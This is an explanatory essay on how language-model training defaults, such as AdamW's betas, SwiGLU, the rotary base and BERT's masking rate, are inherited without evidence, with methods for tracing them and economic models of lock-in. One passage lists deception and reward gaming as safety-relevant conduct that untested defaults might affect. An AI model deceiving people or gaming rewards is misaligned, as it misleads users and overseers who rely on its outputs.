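# Inherited defaults in AI training: how they persist without evidence and what that means for safety

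## How a language model is trained and what counts as an inherited default

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers choose the training text, the shape of the network and the procedure that adjusts the weights, then train the model further to answer questions and decline some requests. Together these choices make up a recipe, which has far more settings than anyone has the time or computing power to test, so developers take most of them from an earlier paper or somebody else's code.

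A default, or convention, is a training choice that a developer carries over from earlier work without reconsidering it. The term describes how the developer arrived at a setting, not its quality. A project usually combines defaults with newly made choices. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes both. The team kept the base model's settings largely identical to those of its predecessor, OLMo 2, but compared four candidate learning rates for the first step of post-training and picked one.

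### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text, and ends with post-training, which shapes how it behaves towards users. Pretraining takes most of the time. For their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days of pretraining out of 56 days in total.

Developers first collect text, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard much of it. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report that they drew 67% of the training mix for Meta's first generation of Llama models from Common Crawl. They removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, and used a small language model to filter out low-quality text. They also trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded those it did not classify as cited. Another 15% of the mix came from C4,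 a ready-made dataset filtered by criteria such as punctuation and the number of words on a page. At this stage, developers usually copy the filter, often by downloading a dataset that someone else has filtered.

A tokeniser then turns the text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. Developers often copy an existing tokeniser. Olmo 3 uses the tokeniser of OLMo 2, which derives from one that OpenAI released. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, reports in its practical guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that many recent developers start from GPT-4's tokeniser and add tokens for more languages.

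The next choice is the architecture, the layout of the network. Nearly all current models are variants of the transformer, a stack of layers that alternate between attention (each token gathers information from earlier ones) and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. Touvron and colleagues made three changes to the transformer and credited each to an earlier model: normalising the input of every sub-layer to GPT-3, the SwiGLU activation function in the feed-forward block to PaLM, and rotary position embeddings, which encode word order as rotations, to GPTNeo. SwiGLU is a typical default at this stage. Developers also copy whole architectures. Hugging Face notes that the first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's.

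With data and network in place, the developer minimises the next-token loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. An optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which each weight would have to move to change it fastest, and takes a small step downhill. It repeats this tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The optimiser and its constants are the defaults that developers copy most literally.

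Post-training usually has several steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same loss on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the three in that order, as Olmo 3 does. This order is customary but not required. *Represented but misread* (2026) records that the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO. The choice copied at this stage is commonly the loss function, such as DPO's, along with its constants. For retraining Olmo 3, *WildTrace* (2026) gives a DPO coefficient of 5 and, for reinforcement learning, clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272, which limit how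 far one update can shift the model's probabilities.

### The AdamW update

AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models for years. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived it from an older method, Adam. In the form that PyTorch's *AdamW* implements (PyTorch is the software library in which most researchers write their models), each step $t$ takes the gradient $g_t$ and keeps two running averages for every weight:

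$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small in the early steps. To correct this bias, the algorithm divides $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$, and divides $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat v_t$. Then it moves the weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

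Five constants govern this.

- The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ cancels the scale of the gradient, so weights with large and small gradients move by amounts of the same order.
- $\beta_1$ sets how long the average of the gradients reaches back. At 0.9 it covers roughly the last ten steps and smooths out the noise of single batches.
- $\beta_2$ does the same for the squared gradients. At 0.95 the memory is about 20 steps, at 0.999 about 1,000. A short memory adapts faster when gradients suddenly grow, and gives a noisier estimate.
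- $\epsilon$ keeps the division from blowing up where recent gradients are close to zero.
- The weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero by a fraction $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. With $\gamma = 3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 0.003% per step.

### The common pretraining recipe

Touvron and colleagues set out their optimiser settings in one short paragraph, and the same lines recur in a great many later papers:

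- the optimiser is AdamW;
- $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$;
- weight decay is 0.1;
- gradient clipping is at 1.0, so that whenever the length of the whole gradient vector exceeds 1.0, the trainer scales it back to 1.0;
- the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak over 2,000 warm-up steps;
- after that it falls along a cosine curve to 10% of the peak.

PyTorch's defaults are 0.999 for $\beta_2$ and 0.01 for weight decay, so someone who writes 0.95 and 0.1 has taken them from other people's language models rather than from the library (the next section traces them further). The usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ does match the library. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) calls it "the PyTorch default" and also cites a study that recommends it for small models.

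Hugging Face found that the optimizer's two betas and weight decay stayed the same across Llama 1, 2 and 3 and across DeepSeek's first three generations. Authors now often give these values a label such as "standard" instead of a reason. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether a model can discover the number zero, calls them "standard parameters" and explains that language-model training is not its main subject. This is a sensible choice for such a study, but it also gives later papers another precedent to cite for the same defaults.

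Papers no longer all follow the recipe exactly. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent comparison of architecture changes, uses it with every value unchanged. Other papers from the same year keep the constants but change the schedule, including *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *Delta-Matching* (2026), a paper on training in 8-bit arithmetic.

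| Source | Betas | Weight decay | Clipping | Warm-up | Learning rate after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2,000 steps | cosine to 10% of peak |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2,000 steps | cosine to 10% of peak |
| *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1 or tuned | 1.0 | 1% of training | cosine to zero |
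| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 100 steps | constant, then decay to 1% of peak |
| *Delta-Matching* | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 952 steps | constant, then linear to zero |

Some developers have also replaced the optimiser. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training most weights with Muon and only the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights with AdamW. Muon is a newer optimiser that updates whole weight matrices after making the directions of each update equally strong. Some of the old settings remain, however. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), AdamW still uses 0.9, 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1, and only $\epsilon$ has changed, to $10^{-20}$. Muon also uses a weight decay of 0.1, and the developers rescale its updates so that they can keep AdamW's learning rate.

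### Four states of evidence

How far to trust a default depends on whether anyone has tested it, and in what setting. The test may be an ablation or a re-test. An ablation changes one choice and holds the rest of the recipe fixed to see what that choice does. A re-test compares a default with an alternative under controlled conditions, after the default has spread. A default can therefore be in one of four states: never tested, tested once in another setting, re-tested and upheld, or re-tested and overturned.

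For an outsider, "never tested" can only mean that no test is public. Hugging Face notes that the DeepSeek-V2 and V3 reports contain no ablations of their changes to the learning-rate schedule, and warns that a published learning rate may have been "picked early in development and never revisited". The developers may have run tests and kept them private. Public records often don't describe what developers did, let alone show why. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria for pretraining, and the average release met 8.9. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six.

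AdamW itself began as a default tested in another setting. Loshchilov and Hutter ran their experiments on image classification, using networks of 11.6 and 25.6 million parameters trained on the same images 100 times or more. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on most of its text only once. The image results don't guarantee that the method carries over to language models, but they aren't evidence against it either. Researchers have since compared optimisers directly on language models, so the case for AdamW no longer rests on another setting, though the case for a particular constant inside it still may.

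Hugging Face re-tested cosine decay, a default schedule for the learning rate. It trained a one-billion-parameter model with cosine decay and with a newer schedule that holds the rate constant and drops it over the last 10% or 20% of training. The final results were similar, so the test upheld the default on quality. Hugging Face still adopted the newer schedule for its own model, because a developer using cosine decay has to fix the length of the run in advance.

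AdamW replaced an inherited default. Common software libraries used to implement Adam's "weight decay" by adding $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to decaying the weights directly, once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate. But Adam also divides the added term by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with large gradients decay less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the decay out of the gradient, into the separate term $\gamma\lambda\theta_{t-1}$ in the formula above, and reduced test error by up to 15% in relative terms.

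A default that suits one training run may not suit another. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* treats the weights as a moving average of past updates and finds that the best length of that average, measured in passes over the dataset, stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. At the peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, a weight decay of 0.1 gives an average over about 33,000 steps. That is roughly an eighth of the smallest LLaMA model's training run (about 250,000 steps) and three quarters of the 44,000-step runs of Zhao and colleagues. If the finding holds for both, 0.1 cannot be the best value for both. The paper's experiments used image models and a small language model, so they give a reason to re-test 0.1 at larger scale but don't establish that it is wrong there.

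A default is "without evidence" if it is in either of the first two states, never tested or tested once in another setting. Such a default is not necessarily wrong. In Hugging Face's experience, borrowed values often work fine when they come from a model of similar design and size. Many successful runs with a default show that it does not wreck training, but they cannot show that it beats an alternative nobody tried.

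### What the tests did not measure

Most of these tests measure validation loss (the average error in predicting the next token on text held out from training) or accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tasks. Safety-relevant behaviour, by contrast, is measurable conduct of the trained model that affects whether people can safely rely on it. It includes harmful compliance (carrying out requests the model should refuse), deception, and reward gaming (earning a high score without doing the task). It also includes the robustness of refusals to rewording or further training, and the readability of reasoning (whether a person can tell from the model's written steps how it reached an answer). The conduct has to be measurable so that researchers can compare numbers when they re-test.

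A default that developers chose for low loss or low cost may also affect conduct that nobody measured at the time, and loss alone cannot show whether it does. Zhao and colleagues trained models that differed only in the attention mechanism. One variant's validation loss was 2.4% above the baseline, and it scored 16 percentage points lower on a set of 12 tasks. Another variant's loss was 3.0% above the baseline, but it scored only 6 points lower. The tasks tested ability, not safety, and the gap appeared mainly in changes to attention. Still, the results show that models with a small difference in loss can differ greatly in what they do.

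Post-training does not necessarily erase the effects of pretraining. Islam and Zaman cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining still showed after identical post-training, although the method also relied on a later step to bring out the effect. The effects of optimisers are uncertain even for capabilities. Hugging Face notes that nobody yet knows whether Muon gives a model different capabilities that the loss does not reveal. A developer who finds that two values of weight decay reach the same loss will normally keep the inherited one, without checking whether the two models refuse the same requests.

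## Tracing a default to the first paper or code that used it

Tracing a default means working back from a setting in a current recipe to the first paper or program that used it. The aim is to find out what evidence supported the setting when it began to spread and how much of that evidence still applies. The trace takes six steps.

1. Write down the exact value and where it stands: in a paper, a configuration file or a library's built-in settings.
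2. Follow the citation next to it, or, if there is none, search the code's history for the change that introduced the value. Check that the cited work contains the value, because authors often cite the inventor of a method and take the constants from somewhere else.
3. Repeat until the trail ends. Read the earliest source whole, with its appendices and code, and note which alternatives its authors tried, at what scale and by what measure.
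4. Note what the experiment was for. Its authors may have varied the setting only in passing, to prove some other point.
5. List what has changed since: model size, data, batch size, hardware and the other settings that the value has to work with.
6. Search forward from the origin for re-tests.

### Adam's constants

Touvron and colleagues name AdamW, cite Loshchilov and Hutter, and then give $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The citation covers only the optimiser, so following it to find the source of $\beta_2 = 0.95$ is misleading. The constants have a separate history, which begins with the original Adam paper.

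In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) offered $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ as good settings "for the tested machine learning problems". Those problems were small: classifying handwritten digits and film reviews, training image networks with a few layers, and training an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) with one hidden layer of 500 units. They report varying $\beta_2$ only for the autoencoder, in an experiment meant to show that Adam needs its bias correction. They tried 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, but nothing as low as 0.95, and got the best results from values close to 1 with the correction in place.

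The Adam paper did give a reason for a $\beta_2$ close to 1, which averages over many steps. A weight that only occasionally gets a non-zero gradient needs a long average because a short one is unreliable. One sentence in the paper gets this backwards and recommends a small $\beta_2$. The paper also included a proof that Adam's average regret, its shortfall against the best fixed choice of weights, shrinks to zero, but the proof was wrong. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) credits an earlier paper with finding the error and proves that the shortfall persists on some sequences of functions. It also quotes the settings of BERT, Google's 2018 text-encoding model, which still used a $\beta_2$ of 0.999.

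The move to 0.95 for Adam's β2 came from OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the value in an appendix without comparing it with 0.999. The GPT-3 team did adjust other settings, lowering the learning rate as the models grew from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and measuring gradient noise to guide the batch size.

OpenAI used 0.95 before GPT-3. *Jukebox* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's music generator, appeared a few weeks earlier and lists 0.95 for models of one billion parameters and 0.925 for one of five billion. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, used 0.95 for an OpenAI image model while trying several learning rates. All three papers state the number without giving a reason, and it may well come from earlier OpenAI code.

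After that, the copying is easy to trace. *OPT* (2022) says its models and hyperparameters "largely follow" GPT-3's, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. That is a sensible motive when a single run is so expensive, but it isn't evidence that a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 beats another value. OPT's largest model also warmed up over 2,000 steps, as did LLaMA a year later. *LLaMA* (2023) lists the same betas, weight decay and clipping threshold, and compares none of them with alternatives. *Llama 2* (2023) kept most of these settings but listed an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the value that Kingma and Ba recommended.

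*Improving Generalization and Convergence by Enhancing Implicit Regularization* (2024) calls the constants "well-tuned" and cites LLaMA, although Touvron and colleagues report no tuning of them. The experiments in the 2024 paper tuned only the peak learning rate, on models of 60 to 229 million parameters. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) searched over four learning rates and four weight decays for an eight-billion-parameter model. The default weight decay of 0.1 performed best, but the search left $\beta_2$ at 0.95.

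In *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, Orvieto and Gower (2025) trained 200 language models of 160 million parameters with AdamW, varying both betas. They found that the best $\beta_2$ rises with $\beta_1$, and that setting the two equal comes close to the best result. Based on 44 more runs at about 410 million parameters, they describe the standard pair, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, as "quite suboptimal". This is evidence against the pair but not against 0.95 itself, since several recent studies use 0.95 for both betas. They also cite work from 2025 in which a lower $\beta_2$ reduced sudden spikes in the loss. That is a reasonable argument for going below 0.999, but OpenAI did not give it in 2020.

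### SwiGLU

The history of SwiGLU is better documented. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it as a change to the feed-forward block. The original block multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function) and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU computes two products and lets one act as a gate on the other:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

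where $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. The extra matrix $V$ adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the width of the block by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair.

Shazeer tested the variants on T5-base, a model of about 220 million parameters that learns by filling gaps in text. He trained each variant once in full and four times for a shorter period to measure the noise between runs. In the short runs, SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.053 in log-perplexity, which is the validation loss on this task, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.010 or less. GEGLU, which differs from SwiGLU only in the gate's activation function, beat SwiGLU by 0.002, well within the noise. The experiment therefore supports gating but gives no reason to choose SwiGLU over GEGLU.

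The benchmark gains were less even. The average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 72.8 to 74.6, but exact-match accuracy on the question-answering set SQuAD rose by only 0.24 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.34. Shazeer had no explanation and joked, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence", but the evidence was better than for most defaults. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood and proposes one, based on how gating changes the course of optimisation.

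Several groups have repeated the comparison. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) used the same family of models as Shazeer, so it confirms the result only for that family. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared SwiGLU with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *ParGLU* (2026) and *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which has no gate, and got opposite results.

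| Source | Setting | Alternative | Result with the alternative | Result with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | T5-base, full run | ReLU | log-perplexity 1.677 | 1.636 |
| *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* | 223 million parameters | ReLU | final loss 1.865 | 1.806 |
| *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* | 112 billion training tokens | GELU | average task score 42.79 | 42.95 |
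| *ParGLU* | 75 million parameters, one seed | squared ReLU | validation loss 3.048 | 3.064 |
| *Training nGPT* | models of up to 30 billion parameters | squared ReLU | baseline | training loss up to 1% lower |

The nGPT result deserves more weight for a large model, because the gap grew with scale and the *ParGLU* comparison used one small model and one seed. But nGPT is an unusual design that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length, and the ranking may depend on that.

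Touvron and colleagues set the width of LLaMA's feed-forward block to two thirds of the usual $4d$, where $d$ is the width of the model. Shazeer had used this factor only to equalise parameter counts in an experiment, and never proposed it as a default. The factor can affect a model's speed. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* reports rejecting SwiGLU for its final model because it ran slowly, then tracing most of the slowdown to the reduced width of 5,456, which did not divide evenly among the GPU's processing units. The paper recommends SwiGLU for future models.

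*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that the Falcon developers also rejected it because they saw no clear gain on tasks and worried about memory on graphics cards with 40 gigabytes. Only the first reason applies to developers with larger cards.

### The base of 10,000 in position encodings

A transformer needs some way to tell the order of its tokens. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the architecture in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), added sine and cosine waves of different lengths to each token's input. For position $p$, the sine waves have the form $\sin(p/10000^{2i/d})$, where $i$ indexes pairs of the input vector's $d$ dimensions. The researchers found that learned position vectors gave nearly identical results, but they published no comparison of 10,000 with another base. Their main task was translation, where the model reads a sentence or so at a time.

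Su and colleagues took the number over in 2021 for rotary embeddings, although it now does a different job. Rotary embeddings add nothing to the input. Inside every attention layer they rotate the $i$-th pair of numbers by an angle $p\,\theta_i$, with

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad b = 10{,}000,$$

where $d$ is now the width of one attention head. The attention between two tokens then depends on the distance between them.

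Over a distance of $p$ tokens, the slowest pair turns by roughly $p/b$ radians, where $b$ is the base. With a base of 10,000, that is about 0.2 radians, or 12 degrees, over a context of 2,048 tokens. Over 131,072 tokens it is about 13 radians, more than two full turns, so even this pair gives the same angle for very different distances. A base of 500,000 reduces the turn over 131,072 tokens to about 15 degrees. Meta reconsidered the inherited base because models visibly needed to handle longer contexts, and raised it to 1,000,000 for Code Llama in 2023 and to 500,000 for Llama 3 in 2024.

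The old value is still in use where contexts are short. *BEAT* (2026), a paper on generating music, follows LLaMA's architecture with a context of 2,048 and a base of 10,000. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the eight-billion-parameter model has the same shape and tokeniser as Llama 3.1 8B but a base of 100,000. Readers therefore can't infer the base from the phrase "Llama architecture" in a paper, and a trace has to start from the configuration itself.

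### BERT's training objectives and its missing bias correction

In 2018 Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to recover the 15% of tokens they had hidden in each passage. They tested what to put in place of a hidden token, but published no comparison of masking rates. Four years later Wettig and colleagues ran one, in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, and found that 40% worked better than 15% for models the size of the larger BERT.

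Meanwhile, the rate had spread beyond text. Chen and colleagues hid pixels with a probability of 0.15, even though they describe images as more redundant than language. If a hidden pixel can be guessed from its neighbours, predicting it is easier than filling in a missing word, which was a reason to try a higher rate.

Devlin and colleagues did run an ablation on BERT's other objective, predicting whether one passage followed another in the original text. Accuracy fell on several tasks when they removed this next-sentence objective. When Liu and colleagues re-tested it in *RoBERTa* (2019), removing it left results the same or slightly better. They suggested that the original ablation might have removed the objective but kept feeding the model paired segments, which would have lowered accuracy for another reason. A trace should therefore record what an ablation changed in the code as well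 as how the paper described it.

The code matters even more for BERT's optimiser. The paper names Adam, but the optimiser in Google's released code left out the bias correction, and widely used libraries copied it. The effect is easy to work out. With a constant gradient, the uncorrected step at time $t$ differs from the correct one by the factor

$$r_t = \frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

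At BERT's values of 0.9 and 0.999, the first step is 3.2 times as large as it should be. The factor rises to about 6.6 at step 12 and is still 3.2 at step 100. In pretraining, a warm-up of 10,000 steps kept the learning rate tiny during this period, so the problem did not show. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may last only a few hundred steps, so the oversized steps make up much of the run.

Users noticed that fine-tuning BERT on small datasets could succeed with one random seed and fail with another. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang et al., 2020) traced much of this instability to the missing bias correction and showed that restoring it made results more stable. Kingma and Ba had already shown in 2014 that training without the correction became unstable when $\beta_2$ was close to 1, especially in the first few epochs.

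Whether a copied mistake matters can depend on another default in the same recipe. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the same omission would do little harm. The first step would be less than half its proper size, and no later step would be more than 10% too large. Orvieto and Gower found that the correction made no difference at their best settings.

Shared software can spread such mistakes across many research groups, whereas a mistake in one group's own program used to stay within that group. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language processing. Some recalled writing code from scratch or using their own group's programs before the field settled on common tools.

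### When a missing ablation misleads

A trace often ends at a paper that states a value without comparing it with alternatives. The developers may still have tested it privately, and some papers briefly mention such tests. Touvron and colleagues mention "exploratory experiments" in which more varied web data improved their model, but give no figures. *Physics of Language Models* says that preliminary runs led the team to drop QK-norm, which normalises vectors before attention compares them, from their largest model. Those runs are not among the 64 the paper reports, so without this remark a reader would have assumed the choice was untested.

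The value itself sometimes suggests whether it was copied or tuned. The 0.925 in *Jukebox* is unlikely to have been copied, and the weight decay also differs between the two sizes of model, at 0.01 for the smaller and 0.002 for the larger. Somebody at OpenAI probably tuned these settings, and may have compared 0.95 with 0.999 in the process. The paper doesn't confirm this, because its ablations concern the audio compressor. A value that exactly matches the predecessor's is more likely to have been copied, though a team may also have tested the old value and kept it.

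A private test would still be of limited use to anyone else. If OpenAI did tune $\beta_2$ in 2020, it did so for its own models, data and batch sizes, and outsiders cannot see how much difference the tuning made or whether the difference exceeded the noise. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, gives typical values of $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 and notes that the best value depends on the model and the training regime. A careful record would say "no public comparison found" and include any hint of a private one. Whoever does the trace should also ask the original developers where possible.

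### A record for any default

The left-hand column below works for any setting. The right-hand column fills it in for $\beta_2$.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the default? | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ in AdamW, usually with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ |
| Where does it appear today? | Most published pretraining recipes, including *Physics of Language Models* |
| What is the earliest use found? | *Jukebox*, a few weeks before GPT-3; an earlier use is possible |
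| What did it replace? | 0.999, from Kingma and Ba |
| How did it spread? | From GPT-3 to *OPT*, by the developers' own account; then LLaMA and *Llama 2*, with the same value |
| What did the originators compare? | Kingma and Ba: 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 on a small autoencoder, to test bias correction. OpenAI: no public comparison found |
| What reason did they give? | For 0.999, sparse gradients. For 0.95, none; the OPT team copied GPT-3's settings partly to avoid instability |
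| Are there signs of a private test? | Yes: 0.925 for the largest Jukebox model |
| What has changed since? | Batches have grown from 128 examples in 2014 to about four million tokens in LLaMA, and models from a few million weights at most to tens of billions |
| Who has re-tested it? | Orvieto and Gower, at 160 and about 410 million parameters, by validation perplexity |
| What is its state? | Re-tested and overturned at about 410 million parameters, as a pair with $\beta_1 = 0.9$; no public comparison found at the scale of GPT-3 or LLaMA |
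| Did anyone measure safety-relevant behaviour? | No such measurement found in these sources |
| What should a developer test next? | 0.9 and 0.95 against 0.95 and 0.95, at the intended batch size, with the learning rate tuned for each |

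## Working out what keeps a default in place

A trace shows where a default came from, but not why developers still use it. It may be the best option they have. They may also keep it because they benefit from using what everyone else uses, because replacing it would take too much work, or because nobody has seen the evidence against it. The remedy depends on the reason. One convincing re-test can get developers to drop a default they copied without knowing the evidence against it, but it will do little to change a default they have spent years building software around.

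### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur worked out how people who each choose sensibly, one after another, can settle on one option by accident. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first day, may decide which side gets ahead, and once that side is far enough ahead, everyone has reason to join it.

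In the formal model, two options, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks an option and keeps it. Half of them (type R) prefer A for its own qualities, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each option also gains a bonus from every earlier adopter, for instance because users find its faults and improve it. After $n_A$ people have chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, the payoffs are:

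| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| Type S | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$, while $r$ and $s$ are the bonuses per earlier adopter. A type S adopter gives up B as soon as $a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B$, which rearranges to

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

The threshold is the difference in appeal divided by the bonus. The economic historian Puffert uses an appeal of 10 for the option a person favours, 8 for the other, and a bonus of 0.1 per adopter, so the threshold is a lead of 2 divided by 0.1, or 20 adopters. If A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, even people who like B better do best by choosing A. Every later adopter then picks A, so its lead keeps growing.

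Until that point the lead behaves like a running count of coin tosses, up one for each type R arrival and down one for each type S. With thresholds of 20 on both sides, it takes 400 adoptions on average to reach one of them. A bonus of 1 instead of 0.1 would cut the threshold to 2 and the average wait to four adoptions, so strong returns to common use can settle a contest before anyone knows much about the options. The chance that A wins follows from the two thresholds, $L_R = (a_R-b_R)/r$ and $L_S = (b_S-a_S)/s$:

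$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{L_R}{L_R + L_S}.$$

If type S adopters prefer B by only 1, A needs a lead of 10 to win while B still needs 20, and A wins two-thirds of the time. A more appealing option is therefore more likely to win, but it can still lose.

Neither outcome is worse for everyone in this version, but Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters have the same preferences. In the figures that Puffert reproduces, A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 per adopter, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen it. A newcomer would then need a subsidy of 15 to try B, whereas the first adopter would have needed 6. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can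 make this worse, since people also join the option they expect others to join.

Increasing returns, where an option improves as more people use it, do not always produce path dependence. If every adopter prefers A and both options improve at the same rate, A wins whatever order they arrive in, and it is the better choice. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues more generally that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. A tight budget can also produce it, because choosing one option uses up resources that the others needed. For example, a developer who uses limited computing time to tune AdamW has less left for trying a rival optimizer.

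Two of Arthur's assumptions fit language models badly. His adopters choose once, whereas a developer can reconsider the recipe with every new model. His bonus also grows without limit, but the thousandth paper that uses AdamW probably adds little to what developers know about it. Arthur notes that both options can survive if the bonuses level off. The most informative choices are those of developers who gain least from common use, such as a company with its own training software and enough staff to maintain it. If they test the alternatives and still choose the common default, it is probably good, but if they tend to choose something else, the bonus is probably keeping everyone else on the default.

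### David's three conditions

Arthur's model leaves out how hard it is to change a choice once it is made. The economist Paul David made this difficulty central to his account. His *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traced the persistence of the typewriter keyboard to three conditions: the parts of a system have to fit each other, users gain from sharing a standard, and the investments are hard to reverse.

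Puffert illustrates them with railway gauge. George Stephenson built early railways to the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's. No gauge-specific equipment from his time is still running, but the gauge persists because a railway never replaces all its track and wheels at once. Each new part has to fit the old ones, and each new line has to fit its neighbours. Training constants remain in use after the models they came from are gone in much the same way.

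The conditions apply to some training defaults far more than to others, as this rough assessment of four defaults indicates.

| Default | What else has to change | Gain from using what others use | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | perhaps the learning rate | comparable results | almost nothing |
| SwiGLU | width of the feed-forward block | ready-made fast code | weights trained with it |
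| AdamW | learning rate, weight decay, code that splits training across machines | published settings to start from | experience of how it fails |
| Tokeniser | the embeddings and output layer, and every weight trained on the old tokens | compatible tools and models | much of the value of existing models |

The notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the condition for leaving an old technology: the gains from the new one, discounted to their present value, have to exceed the switching cost. With a yearly gain $g$, a discount rate $\rho$, a useful life of $T$ years and a switching cost $C$, a developer should switch if

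$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{g}{(1+\rho)^k} > C.$$

A change that saves two million dollars a year for three years is worth less than six million. The sum can be negative for each developer switching alone, even when all of them would gain by switching together, because part of $C$ is the loss of compatibility with other developers.

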